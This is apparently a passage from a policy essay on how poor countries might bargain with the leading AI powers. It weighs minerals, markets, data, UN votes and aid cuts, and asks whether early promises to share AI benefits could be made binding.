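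Working-level American officials attended the Geneva meeting and spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. The United States has put more effort into Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. Chile and Argentina, which have large mineral reserves, joined that month. The first three grants from the partnership's fund will be $1 million to $50 million each. Tanner and colleagues report that many members wanted reassurance that the United States would not cut off their access to American models, as it did with Fable 5.

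China has set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July, according to Xinhua. The founders include Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. If about 130 countries shared these equally, each would get about eight a year. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised thought the new body was more about appearances than clear commitments. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation within a month, so at least one country is trying to keep both suppliers interested.

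Aid budgets give a better idea of how much rich countries will pay. In 2025 official aid fell by 23.1% in real terms, the largest annual drop on record, to $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of donors' combined national income, according to the OECD (2026). The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the total fall, as RTÉ reports. In nominal terms, total aid fell by about $41 billion from 2024, more than 13 times the size of the UN's proposed AI fund.

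Aid is projected to fall another 6.9% in 2026 (Otterstedt and De Fraia, *Aid is shrinking*, 2026), and aid to sub-Saharan Africa by 11.6% (RTP, *Ajuda ao Desenvolvimento deve cair este ano 6,9%*, 2026). Governments could still give more if AI made them much richer, but they are cutting aid while their economies are growing.

### What the Global South can bargain with

If donors will not pay out of generosity, poor countries have to offer or withhold something. Researchers have studied this surprisingly little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a plan for new international institutions, leaves the Global South's bargaining power for further research. Countries within the Global South differ greatly.

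| | India | Gulf states | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 18% of the world's people, 3% of its output | Small but rich | 0.01% of world output |
| Energy and money for data centres | A large grid and some capital | Plenty of both | Too little electricity for its own people |
| Minerals | Some | Mainly oil and gas | Uranium, graphite and rare earths, mostly undeveloped |
| Data | Hundreds of languages, and digital services on a huge scale | Arabic text and some health data | Recordings in Chichewa and other local languages |
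| Votes in the UN General Assembly | 1 | 6 | 1 |

A country gains the most power from minerals when it dominates the supply of one that is hard to replace. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, and when it banned exports of raw ore in 2020, foreign companies built refineries there. The refineries brought Indonesia jobs and exports, but Chinese companies own about three-quarters of the refining capacity. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in 2025 and pushed up the price. But cobalt is used mainly in batteries, so the Congo has less power over chipmakers than over carmakers. Malawi produces too little of any mineral for an export ban to worry a large buyer.

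The Gulf states have gained more by offering energy and money, as Qatar's chip agreement with the United States shows. But only a few countries can offer gas, sites and investment together, so such deals do little for the rest of the Global South.

India's large market gives it a different kind of power. OpenAI has more users there than in any country except the United States, so India could make access to its market depend on local data centres or better terms for Indian developers. It could also tax the use of foreign AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on such taxes, argues that without them, countries that have no chips or AI companies will be left behind because they have little to tax. If Indians spent $10 billion a year on foreign AI, a 10% tax would raise $1 billion. But in 2025 India abolished a 6% tax on foreign companies' online advertising while trying to avoid American tariffs. If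 India could not keep that tax, a smaller country would find it even harder to tax AI.

Data is a weaker bargaining tool because a developer who has copied it does not need to ask for it again. A government can get more for data that keeps changing, such as current health records, but it would have to protect its citizens' privacy. It could also let foreign companies use the records only on computers within the country.

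Votes in the UN General Assembly are the one resource that small countries have in the same amount as large ones. They were enough to approve the scientific panel's members against American opposition, but they cannot produce chips. A vote is worth more in a body where fewer countries have one. In 2006 the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that a developing country's American aid rose by 59% while it held a temporary seat on the Security Council. The increase ended when the country left the Council, so a temporary seat is a poor model for lasting influence.

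Poor countries could get better terms by bargaining together, but their interests differ. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, group India, Brazil and the two largest Gulf economies as countries that want to shape their own rules. Most members of the African Union focus mainly on development, and Pacific and Caribbean islands often depend on rules that others write. Cai and Guan think these countries are unlikely to form a united third force soon, and expect looser cooperation in areas such as cheaper computing power and data in local languages. This seems right, because a Gulf state that can get its own deal for chips has little reason to delay it to seek better terms for Malawi.

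### Whether this bargaining power will shrink

Much of this bargaining power depends on AI companies' present needs. The companies are short of electricity and sites, they want users, and many of their machines need minerals from poor countries. The construction boom could make some of these resources more valuable for several years. A country that can get power stations running quickly may have its best chance to bargain now.

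In the longer run, most of these advantages would probably weaken. Better recycling and new materials could reduce the need for particular minerals. Robots could build power stations in countries that now lack workers. Markets in the Global South would grow in dollars, but foreign companies might be more willing to lose them, because in Latham-Proença's scenario of a ten-year lag, the region's share of world income falls from 18% to 5% in 25 years. If machines replaced workers too, the leading regions might bypass much of the Global South instead of exploiting it, as in one future that *The Invisibility Hypothesis* describes.

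The power to cause harm could instead spread to more countries. If training dangerous AI became cheap, a secret project in almost any country might threaten the rest, and the leaders would need every government's help to stop it. Poor countries could then ask for a lot in return for accepting inspections and safety rules. But a leading state with overwhelming power might find it cheaper to threaten a small country than to pay it, so poor countries could bargain best while the leaders still wanted willing partners.

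### Whether early promises would hold

If poor countries are likely to lose bargaining power, they should seek binding promises now. The leading states have some reason to make such promises while they still need partners and cannot be sure who will be ahead in ten years. China has more reason than the United States, because it has less compute and would benefit from any rule that prevented the leader from taking everything. China might lose interest if it expected to win the race.

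A state that promises early to share could still break its promise when the time comes. Justen lists several ways to make such a promise more credible, including inspections, gradual steps that each side can reverse, and penalties agreed in advance. States could also deposit something valuable with a neutral party and lose it if they broke the agreement. Justen thinks all of these could fail once a state was so far ahead that it could break its promises with almost no consequences.

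A deposit might be too small to secure the promised payments. Suppose the United States promised poor countries 1% of its output each year and deposited one year's payment, $324 billion, as security. If its output then grew by 18% a year, the payment due after ten years would be about $1.7 trillion. The deposit, earning 5% a year, would be worth about $530 billion, so the United States could save far more by stopping the payments than it would lose by giving up the deposit. A deposit of shares in AI companies might keep up better, because their value should rise with the companies' profits. But other countries would need to hold the shares where the United States could not freeze them, which may be impossible for shares in American companies.

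American law is another problem, because a president who makes an agreement without the Senate cannot easily bind the next one. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Even a ratified treaty would hold only if later governments chose to obey it or other countries could punish them for breaking it.

Handing things over at the start avoids much of this difficulty. A country that has received power stations, trained engineers, published models or a legal claim does not have to rely on a future president's goodwill to keep them. But donors often find the safest gifts for recipients hardest to make, because a donor that cannot take something back loses a way to influence the recipient or prevent misuse.

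Poor countries could also accept too little by signing early. A government that gave up all claims to resources in space for $100 million of training might regret it for centuries. Negotiators could protect themselves by asking for a percentage instead of a fixed sum, and by refusing to sign away claims whose value nobody yet knows. An agreement's end date also matters. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the states without nuclear weapons had the most influence when the treaty was due to expire, and they lost much of it when they made the treaty permanent.

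Guterres's call for locked-in access would be a realistic test for the New York session in May 2027. Supplier countries could agree to give six months' notice before cutting off an entire country, except in an emergency, and to explain any emergency cut-off to an independent panel within days. The leading countries would give up little, and the agreement would not by itself change the ranking of states. But it would give poor countries time to arrange another supplier, and if a leading country broke it, poor countries would find out while they still had bargaining power.
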